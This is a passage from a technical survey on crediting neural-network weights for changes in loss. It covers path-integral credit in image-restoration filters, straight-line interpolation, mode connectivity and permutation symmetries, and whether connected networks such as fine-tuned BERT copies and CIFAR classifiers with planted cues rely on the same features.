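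Another ablation supports the same conclusion. Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, so the researchers removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In Pythia-1B, removing one head in the first layer left only 5 recited and 1 recollected sequence intact. The loss on the controls rose by about 0.25 nats, so this ablation did more general damage than removing the smaller sets of weights. A single early head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages, but it could pass on information from the prompt that later layers need to continue them. In the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, removing one head didn't have this effect.

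MLPs could hold the text while attention supplies the cue for retrieving it, so disabling either would stop recall. This would also fit Nguyen, Norman and Reddy's transplant experiment, in which restoring old MLP weights brought back some forgotten strings. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their ablations affect other predictions. Testing whether the ablated model can still repeat a new string from earlier in its prompt would show whether it had lost particular memorised strings or a more general ability to use context.

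## Image-restoration filters: integrating along a straight line

Researchers can also compute credit without following the training trajectory. They take two networks of the same design, one with a skill and one without it, and integrate the gradient along the straight line between their weights. The credits still add up to the difference in loss between the two networks, but each weight's share may differ from its share along the training trajectory.

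Most of this research has used image-restoration networks, which remove damage such as blur, noise or haze from photographs. Each filter in these networks is a small grid of weights.

### Credit along the line

Let θ̄ be the weights of the network without the skill, called the baseline, and θ the weights of the network that has it, called the target. The credit of weight i is

Cᵢ = (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(θ̄ + α(θ − θ̄)) dα

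where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the target. Every weight moves at a constant speed along the line, so its credit is its total change multiplied by its average slope. This is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed for the pixels of an input image, with weights in place of pixels.

In practice, a program averages the slopes at N evenly spaced points:

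Cᵢ ≈ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ) × (1/N) Σₖ gᵢ(θ̄ + (k/N)(θ − θ̄)), for k = 1 to N

For the two-weight network with the loss 1 − xy, a sum over 100 points gives each weight a credit of −0.505 instead of −0.5, because it includes the slope at the target but not at the baseline.

The choice of baseline determines what the credits explain. The credits cover everything the target has learned about images if the baseline has random weights, but mostly concern removing blur if the baseline can already do everything else.

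### Filters that remove blur or noise

*Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this form of the method. Super-resolution turns a small image into a larger, more detailed one, and it is "blind" when the small image also has unknown damage. Many networks for this task had a separate branch to identify the damage. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary networks without this branch did about as well, and wanted to know how those networks handled different kinds of damage.

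The researchers trained a baseline network to enlarge clean images. They then produced the target network by fine-tuning the baseline on images to which they had randomly added blur, noise, both or neither. The loss was the squared difference between the network's output and the undamaged original. They evaluated its slopes at 100 points along the line.

A filter's deblurring score was the sum of the absolute values of its weights' credits on blurry images, minus the same sum for noisy images, averaged over a set of photographs. A filter with sums of 0.5 for blur and 0.4 for noise scores only 0.1, while one with 0.3 and 0 scores 0.3. Without the subtraction, the top deblurring filters were also necessary for removing noise. Because the scores use absolute values, they don't add up to the change in loss, and a filter whose change raised the loss can rank as high as one whose change lowered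 it.

Xie and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 1% of filters with the baseline's filters from the same positions, a procedure they call masking. This fits the score better than setting the weights to zero. Replacing the deblurring filters stopped the network from removing blur, but it still removed noise. Replacing the denoising filters had the opposite effect.

The table compares four ways of choosing the 1% of filters to replace. It shows how much the network's output changes on blurry images after replacing deblurring filters, and on noisy images after replacing denoising filters. The change is measured as the mean squared difference in image gradients (the differences between neighbouring pixels), in thousandths. SRResNet has shortcuts between layers, and the plain network has nine convolutional layers. The input-path method also integrates the slopes of the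 filters, but it changes the input image along the path instead of the weights.

| Filters chosen by | SRResNet, blur | SRResNet, noise | Plain network, blur | Plain network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line credit | 6.68 | 6.62 | 6.42 | 1.78 |
| Input path | 4.31 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Size of weight change | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

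The third row is the most useful control. Replacing the filters that changed most moves the weights further than replacing any other set of the same size, but it had much less effect than replacing the credited filters. The greater effect of replacing the credited filters therefore isn't explained by a larger change to the weights. The ranking by credit also came first on a second set of photographs.

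In *Supplementary File for Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues also moved the selected filters gradually between their baseline and target values while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The strength of the denoising or deblurring changed smoothly, which is further evidence that these filters control it.

In the same document, Xie and colleagues compare baselines. When they scored filters against a network with random or all-zero weights, the top 1% had much less effect. On an example blurry image, replacing the filters found using the fine-tuning baseline changed the output by 9.1 units, nearly as much as switching to the whole baseline network (9.8). Replacing those found using the random and all-zero baselines changed it by 0.6 and 2.1 units. The researchers conclude that a good baseline should lack only the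 skill in question, still produce an image with the same content, and have weights close to the target network's.

### Training only the selected filters

Masking shows that a trained network depends on the selected filters. Xie and colleagues also tested whether training filters at those positions is a good way to learn the skill. They returned to the baseline and trained only 1% of its filters. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by about 3 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error halves.

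| Filters trained | Deblurring | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.20 dB | 26.71 dB |
| 1% chosen by credit for the same task | 28.05 dB | 25.79 dB |
| 1% chosen by credit for the other task | 27.46 dB | 25.59 dB |
| 1% chosen at random | 27.03 dB | 25.53 dB |

Choosing filters by credit closed almost half the gap between training a random 1% and training the whole network for deblurring, but less than a quarter of it for denoising. The top deblurring filters were mostly in the later layers, while the denoising filters were spread more evenly, so the advantage for deblurring may come partly from choosing the right layers. This could be tested by comparing them with randomly chosen filters, taking the same number from each layer as the credit method did. Filters chosen by the size of their weight change did worse than random ones on both tasks.

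The researchers also used the scores to identify the damage in an image by checking how many of the image's top filters were among the known deblurring or denoising filters. Accuracy was 98% for noise and 96% for blur. But computing the scores requires the undamaged original, so this version couldn't classify a photograph when only the damaged copy was available.

Park, Lee and Chun (2023), in *All-in-one Image Restoration for Unknown Degradations Using Adaptive Discriminative Filters*, used the scores to decide where to add filters. Their baseline already removed rain, noise and blur, and each target was a copy fine-tuned on one of the three. The scores therefore describe how the network specialised in a task it had already learned. They froze the baseline and trained extra filters for each task. Adding these at the highest-scoring 1% of positions raised average PSNR from 29.90 to 30.38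 dB, compared with 29.93 dB for random positions and 30.12 dB for the positions with the largest weight changes. Choosing by weight change took five times as many extra filters to match choosing by score.

*IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same integral to fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation. It integrated along the line from the original weights to the current fine-tuned ones and used the scores to help decide how large the added matrices should be in each layer. At the same parameter budget, this was more accurate than adding matrices of the same size to every layer.

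To save time, Cui and colleagues evaluate the slope at the two ends of the line and at only one random point between them for each mini-batch. Their formula doesn't scale up that one point to stand in for the points it replaces. If the slope is constant, the estimate is only 2/N of the correct score, however many batches they average. The paper's error bound goes to zero in this case, so the bound can't be right as stated. The missing factor matters less for the ranking, because the final score is a ratio and any common factor cancels, but the two ends together still count as much as everything between them.

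A network may also need the selected weights for other things. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) used a randomly sampled version of the straight-line integral to choose weights in a language model. Changing those weights affected the intended behaviour, but it damaged the model's other abilities more than changing weights chosen by a learned mask did.

### Adding restoration tasks one at a time

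*Restoring without Forgetting* uses straight-line credit to teach a network new tasks without returning to old data. Its baseline is a network trained to reproduce its input, damage included. For each new task, the method works as follows:

1. It trains the whole network on the task for 1,000 steps, and the result is the target.
2. It computes credits at 50 points along the line from the baseline to this target.
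3. It selects the layers with the highest scores, then the highest-scoring filters within them. The cutoff adapts to the spread of the scores.
4. It adds some further filters with high scores that are unlike those already selected.
5. It returns all other weights to their earlier values and freezes them.
6. For another 150,000 steps, it trains small matrices that generate new values for the selected filters, partly from filters stored for earlier tasks.

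This method uses credit to decide which weights to change, whereas Synaptic Intelligence uses it to decide which weights to protect. The system saves each task's filters separately and puts them back into the network when an image needs them. This would prevent forgetting even if the filters had been selected at random, so the lack of forgetting is no evidence that the scores are right. The system also has to identify the task at test time. It did so correctly for 97.1% of images, and the mistakes lowered PSNR by an average of 0.32 dB.

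In the main experiment, a transformer-based network learned to remove rain, then haze, then snow, and finally to brighten dark images. The network's average PSNR over the four tasks was 29.28 dB, compared with 14.24 dB after ordinary fine-tuning on each task in turn. Low-rank adaptation reached 27.64 dB with 0.26 million added parameters and 29.14 dB with 1.73 million. A leading system trained on all the tasks together reached 29.49 dB.

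The paper reports 0.17 million added parameters for its method, but this figure can't include all the stored filters. In a ten-task test, the method stored an average of 3.7% of the network's size per task, about the same as low-rank adaptation with rank-8 matrices (3.5%).

The ablations used a different network and three kinds of artificial damage. The full system averaged 35.57 dB. The average fell to 35.32 dB without the selection of layers, 35.18 dB without the selection of filters within layers, and 35.12 dB without the store of earlier filters. Each part helped a little, but none of the ablations trained randomly chosen filters while keeping the rest of the system. Park and colleagues' experiment made that comparison, so it is better evidence for selecting filters by credit.

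The paper compares selected and random filters in a masking test that resets them to their baseline values. The table gives PSNR in dB, first for the selected filters and then for the same number of random filters.

| Filters reset | Haze | Snow | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.85 | 20.23 |
| 0.1% | 23.15 / 26.95 | 26.34 / 27.75 | 19.29 / 20.76 |
| 1% | 16.10 / 18.79 | 20.19 / 23.73 | 13.16 / 18.01 |
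| As many as the task's selected filters (2–3%) | 15.48 / 18.74 | 19.00 / 20.72 | 8.72 / 15.47 |
| Damaged image, unprocessed | 15.55 | 18.94 | 9.72 |

Resetting all the selected filters removed essentially the whole improvement on each task. For haze, the network then returned the hazy image almost unchanged, so it could no longer remove haze but otherwise still worked. But resetting the same number of random filters also removed about 73% of the improvement for haze, 80% for snow and 45% for low light. The difference between selected and random filters is clearer when fewer are reset.

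The test may also be partly circular. The paper calls the reset filters "generated", which suggests that the tested networks came from the method itself. If so, the method had trained only the selected filters on the task, so resetting them was bound to remove most of the skill. The test would then show that those filters can carry the skill, but not that they would have carried it after ordinary training. Xie and colleagues' masking test avoids this problem because their fine-tuning could change every filter.

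By the tenth task, 88.3% of the selected filters were ones the method had already selected for earlier tasks, and the paper notes that resetting one task's filters can harm another. Some overlap is natural, since five of the ten tasks were denoising at different strengths. The baseline may have added to the overlap. The score multiplies each weight's slope by its distance from the baseline, and filters trained for earlier tasks have already moved away from it, so they start with an advantage.

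### The line and the training path

A successful masking test supports the choice of filters whether or not the straight line resembles the training path, because it directly tests which filters the finished network depends on. It doesn't confirm the size of each credit. In the two-weight network, the straight line credits each weight with −½, but resetting either one raises the loss by 1. This is because the line splits the effect of their interaction between the two weights, while resetting either weight removes all of it. So a small set of filters can be necessary for an entire skill even if many others contributed to it.

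None of these studies computed credit along both the straight line and the training path of the same network, and there seems to be no published comparison elsewhere. Xie and colleagues' set-up would suit such a comparison because fine-tuning started at the baseline and ended at the target, so both routes have the same endpoints. Researchers could save the weights during fine-tuning, rank the filters by credit along each route and mask the top 1% from each ranking. *Restoring without Forgetting* would be harder to use because training on each new task starts from the network left by the previous task, not from the baseline. Its line also ends at the weights reached after the first 1,000 steps on the new task, long before training is complete.

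## Straight lines and low-loss paths between networks

The loss along straight lines between networks is much better documented than the credit each weight receives along them. Researchers have measured this loss for more than a decade, mostly to find out why gradient descent works so well, and they have also found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. These results matter for credit because each weight's share depends on the path taken, even though the total depends only on the loss at the two ends.

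Instead of the training trajectory, the path integral can follow the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones, or a low-loss path that a search program constructs between two trained networks. Along a path between two networks with equal loss, the credits add up to zero, so either positive and negative credits cancel or every credit is zero.

### From the initial weights to the trained ones

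Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, mixed the initial and final weights in varying proportions,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_start + αθ_end

and measured the loss from α = 0 to α = 1. They did this for seven models, including image classifiers and a network that predicts text. In most of them, the loss fell smoothly along the line. They concluded that these tasks were "relatively easy to optimize", because an optimiser that knew the right direction could walk straight downhill.

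The optimiser took a different path. In one of the models, the straight line crossed a poor local minimum that training had gone around. Credit along that line would include the rise in loss on the way out of that minimum, even though the optimiser never entered it.

The smooth descent also turned out to be typical of small networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with larger image classifiers, measuring the test loss at 100 points along the line. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss fell only between the last two points, which span about a hundredth of the line.

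This is a practical problem for straight-line credit. The image-restoration studies averaged the slope at 50 or 100 evenly spaced points. On a line like ResNet-50's, only the last point would lie beyond the plateau. That point is the trained network, where the slopes are close to zero, so the estimated credits could miss most of the fall in loss. Xie and colleagues avoided such a line by starting from a network that could already enlarge clean images. A plateau might be one reason their random and all-zero baselines worked badly.

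*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the plateau mainly to the biases in the last layer. Suppose a network has r layers and starts from very small weights. At a fraction α of the way along the line, each layer's weights are about α times their final size, so the signal that passes through all the layers is about αʳ times its final size. The output biases act only once, so they are α times their final size. Halfway along the line, a ten-layer network therefore has about a thousandth of its final signal but half of its final biases, and it assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. When Wang and colleagues trained networks without biases, the plateau in the error became much shorter or disappeared. It also shrank when they kept the biases but replaced the straight line with a curve along which the biases grew in step with the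 signal.

The same mechanism distorts the credits. If two equally common classes have final output biases of +1 and −1, then halfway along the line, with almost no signal from the image, these biases raise the loss from 0.69 to 0.81, so their credit over the first half is positive. In training, the biases may have lowered the loss at every step, because they changed while the network was learning to tell the classes apart. The straight line does not preserve the order of events in training. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyse, for example, a class's bias starts to fall once the network has learned that class, so the class it learns last ends up with the largest bias.

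Along some lines, the loss doesn't even fall steadily. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that large learning rates, Adam and batch normalisation all made the loss more likely to rise somewhere along the line. With batch normalisation and a learning rate of 0.01, it did so for 20 of 24 small image classifiers trained with Adam, but for none of the 24 trained with SGD. A rise was also more likely in networks whose weights had moved further. The researchers also prove that, under squared error, the loss falls steadily if the network's output traces a curve that turns through less than 90 degrees in total.

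Their most informative result for crediting weights came from drawing lines to a trained network from random initialisations other than its own. The loss along these lines behaved much as it did on the line from the true starting point, so a smooth fall in loss is no evidence that a line resembles the route the optimiser took.

The shape of the loss along the line also doesn't show how well training went. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, starting weights, optimiser and design of image classifiers, and found no reliable link between the shape and the test accuracy. In one experiment, they started new training runs from the highest point of a barrier. These runs began at a higher loss than runs from ordinary random weights, but they learned faster, ended up more accurate, and had no barrier on their own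 lines.

### How straight the training path is

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained small networks to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting examples. They used two kinds of loss: the squared error in the equation, and a physical energy that the correct solution minimises. On a one-dimensional problem, the loss fell steadily along all 60 straight lines from initial to final weights. On a harder problem, a twisted elastic disk, it fell steadily along 18 of 20 lines, while one of the other two had a flat stretch and the other had a small barrier.

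To measure how straight the trajectory itself was, they calculated the "acceleration" of the weights:

a = (θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁) / η²

where η is the learning rate. This is zero when two successive steps are identical. On the one-dimensional problem, acceleration fell as training converged and then oscillated strongly near the minimum. Dividing it by the squared speed gave a more nearly constant value before convergence, so the path kept bending at a fairly even rate.

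However, this measure also picks up changes in speed along a straight path. With η = 1, for example, a weight that moves in a straight line from 0 to 1 to 3 has an acceleration of 1, and dividing by the squared speed gives ¼. Only the part of the acceleration perpendicular to the direction of travel measures how the path turns.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard also found that two directions accounted for 92% to 97% of the variance in the training paths. This is more than the 80% that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived for a long random walk, but it measures how flat a path is, not how straight. A semicircle lies in a plane but is 57% longer than the line between its ends, and the area between the two routes can still shift credit from one weight to another.

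In larger networks, Frankle drew straight lines to the final weights from many points along the training path. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, barriers first appeared on lines starting at about step 16 of more than 62,000. They disappeared for lines starting after about step 8,000 in VGG-16 and step 2,000 in ResNet-20. For ResNet-50, barriers appeared at about step 256 and lasted until about step 50,000 of 112,590. Lines from later points stay in a region of low loss, although the training path may still curve within it.

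Methods like Honarvar's, which draw straight lines between consecutive checkpoints, use much shorter segments and may avoid these barriers. But the results are a reason to save checkpoints more often early in training.

### A barrier between two equal solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues also drew lines between separately trained networks and found that the loss rose in the middle. They explained this with a model of two weights, whose solutions lie along a curve. With a factor of ½ added for convenience, its loss is

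L = ½(uv − 1)²

The output is the input multiplied by uv, so every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. Two such points are (1, 1) and (2, ½).

If the weights move from one to the other along the curve, the slopes (uv − 1)v and (uv − 1)u are zero everywhere, so both weights get zero credit. Along the straight line, u = 1 + t and v = 1 − t/2, with t running from 0 to 1. The error uv − 1 is then t(1 − t)/2, and the loss rises to 1/128 at the midpoint before falling back to zero. The credits are

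C_u = ∫₀¹ ½t(1 − t)(1 − ½t) dt = +1/16

C_v = −½ ∫₀¹ ½t(1 − t)(1 + t) dt = −1/16

Each credit is eight times as large as the highest loss on the line. In the terms used for training, u "hurt" and v "helped", but the network has learned nothing between the two points, so the credit reflects only the route. The labels swap if the weights travel in the other direction.

Along uv = 1, the credits are zero because the weights stay at the bottom of the valley, where the loss has no slope in any direction. Constant loss along a path isn't enough to make the credits zero, as the earlier example of rescaling drift showed.

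Researchers measure the barrier between networks a and b as the largest rise above a straight-line average of their losses. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the usual definition:

B = max over λ of { L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] }

with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, B is 1/128. When B is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

### Searching for a low-loss path

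Large networks have no formula for the bottom of the valley, so a program has to search for it. Two groups published methods in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fix the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, and join them with a curve that has one adjustable point, θ:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

This is a quadratic Bézier curve that bends towards θ. At each step, the program picks a random t, calculates the gradient of the loss at φ(t), and moves θ to lower the loss there. Repeating this reduces the average loss along the curve. The method also works with two straight segments that meet at θ.

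The table shows the highest test error along each route. The last column compares the length of the curve with that of the straight line.

| Network and data | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 1.55 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 2.13 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.83 |
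| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% | 1.52 |

Along the straight line between two good VGG-16 networks, the error reaches 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A curve between them about one and a half times as long avoids this rise in error.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to study how molecules change shape. It starts with a chain of points along the straight line between two networks. Each point moves to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the chain. If the points could also slide along the chain, they would collect in the valleys at either end and leave none on the highest stretch. The method keeps the points evenly spaced and adds more where the loss between two neighbours is much higher than expected.

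The researchers connected ten trained networks of each design. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.016 at the solutions to 0.032 at the highest points of the paths, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The barriers were larger on CIFAR-100, where the loss for ResNet-56 rose from 0.04 to 0.30. "Essentially no barriers" is fair by comparison with an untrained network, whose loss would be 4.6, but the loss wasn't constant along the paths. Each path gives only an upper limit on the barrier, since a better search might find a lower route. For the same reason, failing to find a low-loss path doesn't show that none exists.

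Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found low-loss Bézier curves for their one-dimensional problem, but for the elastic disk the search succeeded only when the two networks had started from similar weights. They couldn't tell whether the other solutions were disconnected or just hard to connect.

Both 2018 groups measured the loss along their paths, not the credits. The credits between two networks with the same loss sum to zero, but individual credits needn't be small. In a valley shaped like ½hx² with curvature h = 100, the slope is 1 at a loss of only 0.005. A long path that runs slightly up the side of such a valley could shift a lot of credit from one weight to another.

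The choice of path would matter too. Garipov and colleagues searched twice for a low-loss path between the same two VGG-16 networks, which were only 50 units apart. Both searches found one, but the bends in the two paths were 29.6 units apart. There is no reason to think that the two paths would give every weight the same credit.

### Networks with a shared beginning

A straight low-loss path connects some pairs of trained networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two trained copies, and counted them as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

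Copies that separated at the start of training were usually not connected, even though they had identical initial weights. In all but the smallest network, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. Copies became connected if they shared the first part of training before separating. This part was 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, and about 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

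The result depended on the state of the network when the copies were made, not on how much training remained. Copies that separate later normally have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for the full number of steps after they separated. The results were practically the same.

The two copies have the same credits for the steps they shared. Because the loss usually falls fastest early in training, those steps could make their total credits look similar. But a straight line with low loss between the copies doesn't show that their credits also agreed after they separated.

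### Reordering the neurons

Networks with different starting weights can be far apart just because their units are in a different order. For example, two ReLU units together copy the input to the output if one has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other has −1 for both. Swapping the units doesn't change the function. But halfway along the straight line between the two versions, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

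If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss rises from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Each weight gets a credit of +⅛ as the loss rises and −⅛ as it falls, for a total of zero. The weights can therefore have zero total credit even when the path crosses a high barrier, while in the uv example the credits were larger although the barrier was low.

Draxler and colleagues use a similar swap to explain why large networks have low-loss paths. A network with a spare unit can swap two others without any rise in loss. The spare takes over one unit's function, and that unit can then change into the other.

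In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by SGD would be linearly connected if their units were in matching order. *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, supported this a year later with algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. According to *BUMP* (2026), that evidence came only from networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and later research extended it to other kinds of normalisation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes several ways to find the matching order, such as comparing units by their weights or by their responses to the same inputs. It also describes networks in which some weights are fixed to different values for each unit, so the units are not interchangeable. These networks can be linearly connected without reordering.

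Recent results suggest that reordering is not sufficient and not always necessary. Transformers have further symmetries, including rotations of the internal space that carries information between layers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for these as well in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between image transformers. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that networks merged without any reordering perform better as their width increases and eventually match the originals.

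Size alone doesn't guarantee a low barrier in language models, though. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that the barrier stayed low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for the similarly sized OLMo-7B.

These symmetries affect how researchers can compare credits from different training runs. Reordering the units only relabels the weights, so each weight keeps its credit, but comparing weights in the same position in two networks is meaningless unless their units are in matching order. A rotation mixes the weights within a matrix, so if two transformers are connected only after a rotation, researchers can't use their original credits to compare them weight by weight.

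### From connected networks to training credit

Two networks can have very different training credits even when they compute the same function and a path of zero loss joins them. Suppose gradient flow minimises L = ½(uv − 1)² from two starting points. From tiny, equal weights, it reaches (u, v) = (1, 1), and each weight gets a credit of about −0.25, half of the total fall in loss. From (1.94, 0), it reaches (2, ½) and the loss again falls by ½, but u gets a credit of −0.005, about 1% of the total, and v gets −0.495.

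If the first run continues along uv = 1 until its weights also reach (2, ½), the extension adds no credit, so u and v keep their −0.25 each. The two runs then end at the same weights with different credits. Each division is correct for its own run, so the zero-loss path gives no basis for choosing between them.

Connectivity shows that a weight can have high credit without needing the particular value it reached in training. In the uv network, u can move from 1 to 2 without raising the loss if v falls to ½ at the same time. If v stays at 1, the same change in u raises the loss to ½. The solution requires a relationship between the weights, and resetting one weight while holding the others fixed tests only part of it.

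A low-loss path also doesn't show that the networks at its ends use the same features, since different rules can give equally good answers. A more direct test of whether credit agrees between two networks would be to record both training runs, match the units of the finished networks, and correlate the credits of corresponding weights. Comparing pairs of runs that split at different points in training would show how much of any agreement comes from the steps they shared.

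## Whether networks joined by an easy path use the same features

Cows usually stand on grass, so an image classifier can learn to recognise them by their shape or by the green background. Both rules work on ordinary photographs, and only unusual ones, such as a cow on a beach, show which rule a network uses. In 2022, two research groups examined whether the loss between two networks could also reveal this. Their work led to three claims, which need separate evidence:

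- A barrier on the straight line means that the networks rely on different features.
- No barrier means that they rely on the same features.
- A curved low-loss path can join two networks even if their features differ.

### Text classifiers that fall into groups

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. For each task, the copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and, for two of the three tasks, in the random starting values of the final layer.

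In the main task, 100 copies had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often judge correctly just by checking whether the sentences share words, but this shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The researchers measured accuracy on such pairs from a diagnostic set called HANS, so a model that relied entirely on shared words would score zero.

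The researchers measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples at every tenth of the straight line between each pair of models. They call the largest barrier on any stretch of the line the convexity gap, and they used these gaps to sort the models into groups. One group had only 12 models. They repeated the analysis for 100 copies that detected duplicate questions and 48 that judged whether sentences were grammatical.

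The table gives each group's average score. The second row for each task is a diagnostic test. F1 and the Matthews correlation are scores for two-way classification, and a perfect score on either is 1. The last column is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation in the larger group.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
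| Inference, misleading shared words (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| Duplicate questions, rearranged words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| Grammar, familiar sources (Matthews) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| Grammar, new sources (Matthews) | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

On the inference task, the two groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs but differed greatly on the misleading ones. The difference is still one of degree, because even the larger group got 70% of the misleading pairs wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that avoided a different shortcut, matching whole phrases, tended to belong to the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group used sentence structure, while the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words.

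The other tasks are weaker evidence. In the duplicate-question task, the groups differed more clearly on ordinary examples than on rearranged ones, and the researchers accept that sensitivity to word order may not be the right way to describe the difference. In the grammar task, the smaller group contained only one model.

The barriers may also simply reflect the distance between two models' weights. Grouping models by that distance produced strong groups too, and these also predicted scores on the misleading pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, they found barriers of a similar size but no clear groups. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat groups of solutions across random seeds as only one of three signs of a specialised mechanism, along with sudden changes during training and trends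 across model sizes.

### Photographs with planted cues

BERT's shortcuts arose by chance, but in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three datasets so that they could control which networks learned them. In the first, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position indicated the class. In the second, which used CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together indicated the class. In the third, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that identified the photograph's class.

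These cues are easier to learn than the objects in the photographs, so networks trained with the cues rely on them more than on the objects. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, and tested them on four versions of the images: with the correct cue, with no cue, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a photograph of something else.

They define a network as invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute doesn't raise its loss. They call two networks "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same attributes. This definition is based on behaviour, so two modular-addition networks that use different frequencies would probably count as similar, although their weights carry out different calculations.

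The straight line between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them had a loss barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. They easily found curved low-loss paths between the same networks, but accuracy on the altered images changed along these paths, so the networks there relied on the box to different degrees.

The researchers also fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, using photographs without boxes. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned ones stopped relying on the box. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier on images with boxes, and the networks still followed the box when it was present. But a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate if the original networks had seen a box in every training image. Those networks had learned nothing useful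 about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change what they relied on.

This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the learning rate also affects how far the weights move. A network that has hardly moved is likely to have no barrier and to behave much as it did before, even if neither causes the other. Comparing networks that moved equally far but relied on the box to different degrees would separate the two explanations.

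### Creating a barrier to change the cue

Lubana and colleagues then used barriers to remove a network's reliance on a cue. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), starts from a network θ_C that relies on the cue and trains a new network θ, using 2,500 images without the cue. It alternates between steps that lower three terms:

- the ordinary loss on the images without the cue
- a barrier term, |1 − L_cue((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)|, which pushes the loss on images with the cue towards 1 at random points t along the line between the two networks
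- an invariance term, which makes the network's average internal response to each class the same with and without the cue.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 after the original network had trained on data in which 70% of the images had a cue. Each cell lists CIFAR-10 first, then CIFAR-100. If a network ignores the cue, its accuracy should be about equal across the first three columns, and in the last it should be near 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

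| Fine-tuning | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 / 40.3 | 98.6 / 99.6 | 27.7 / 12.3 | 78.6 / 89.8 |
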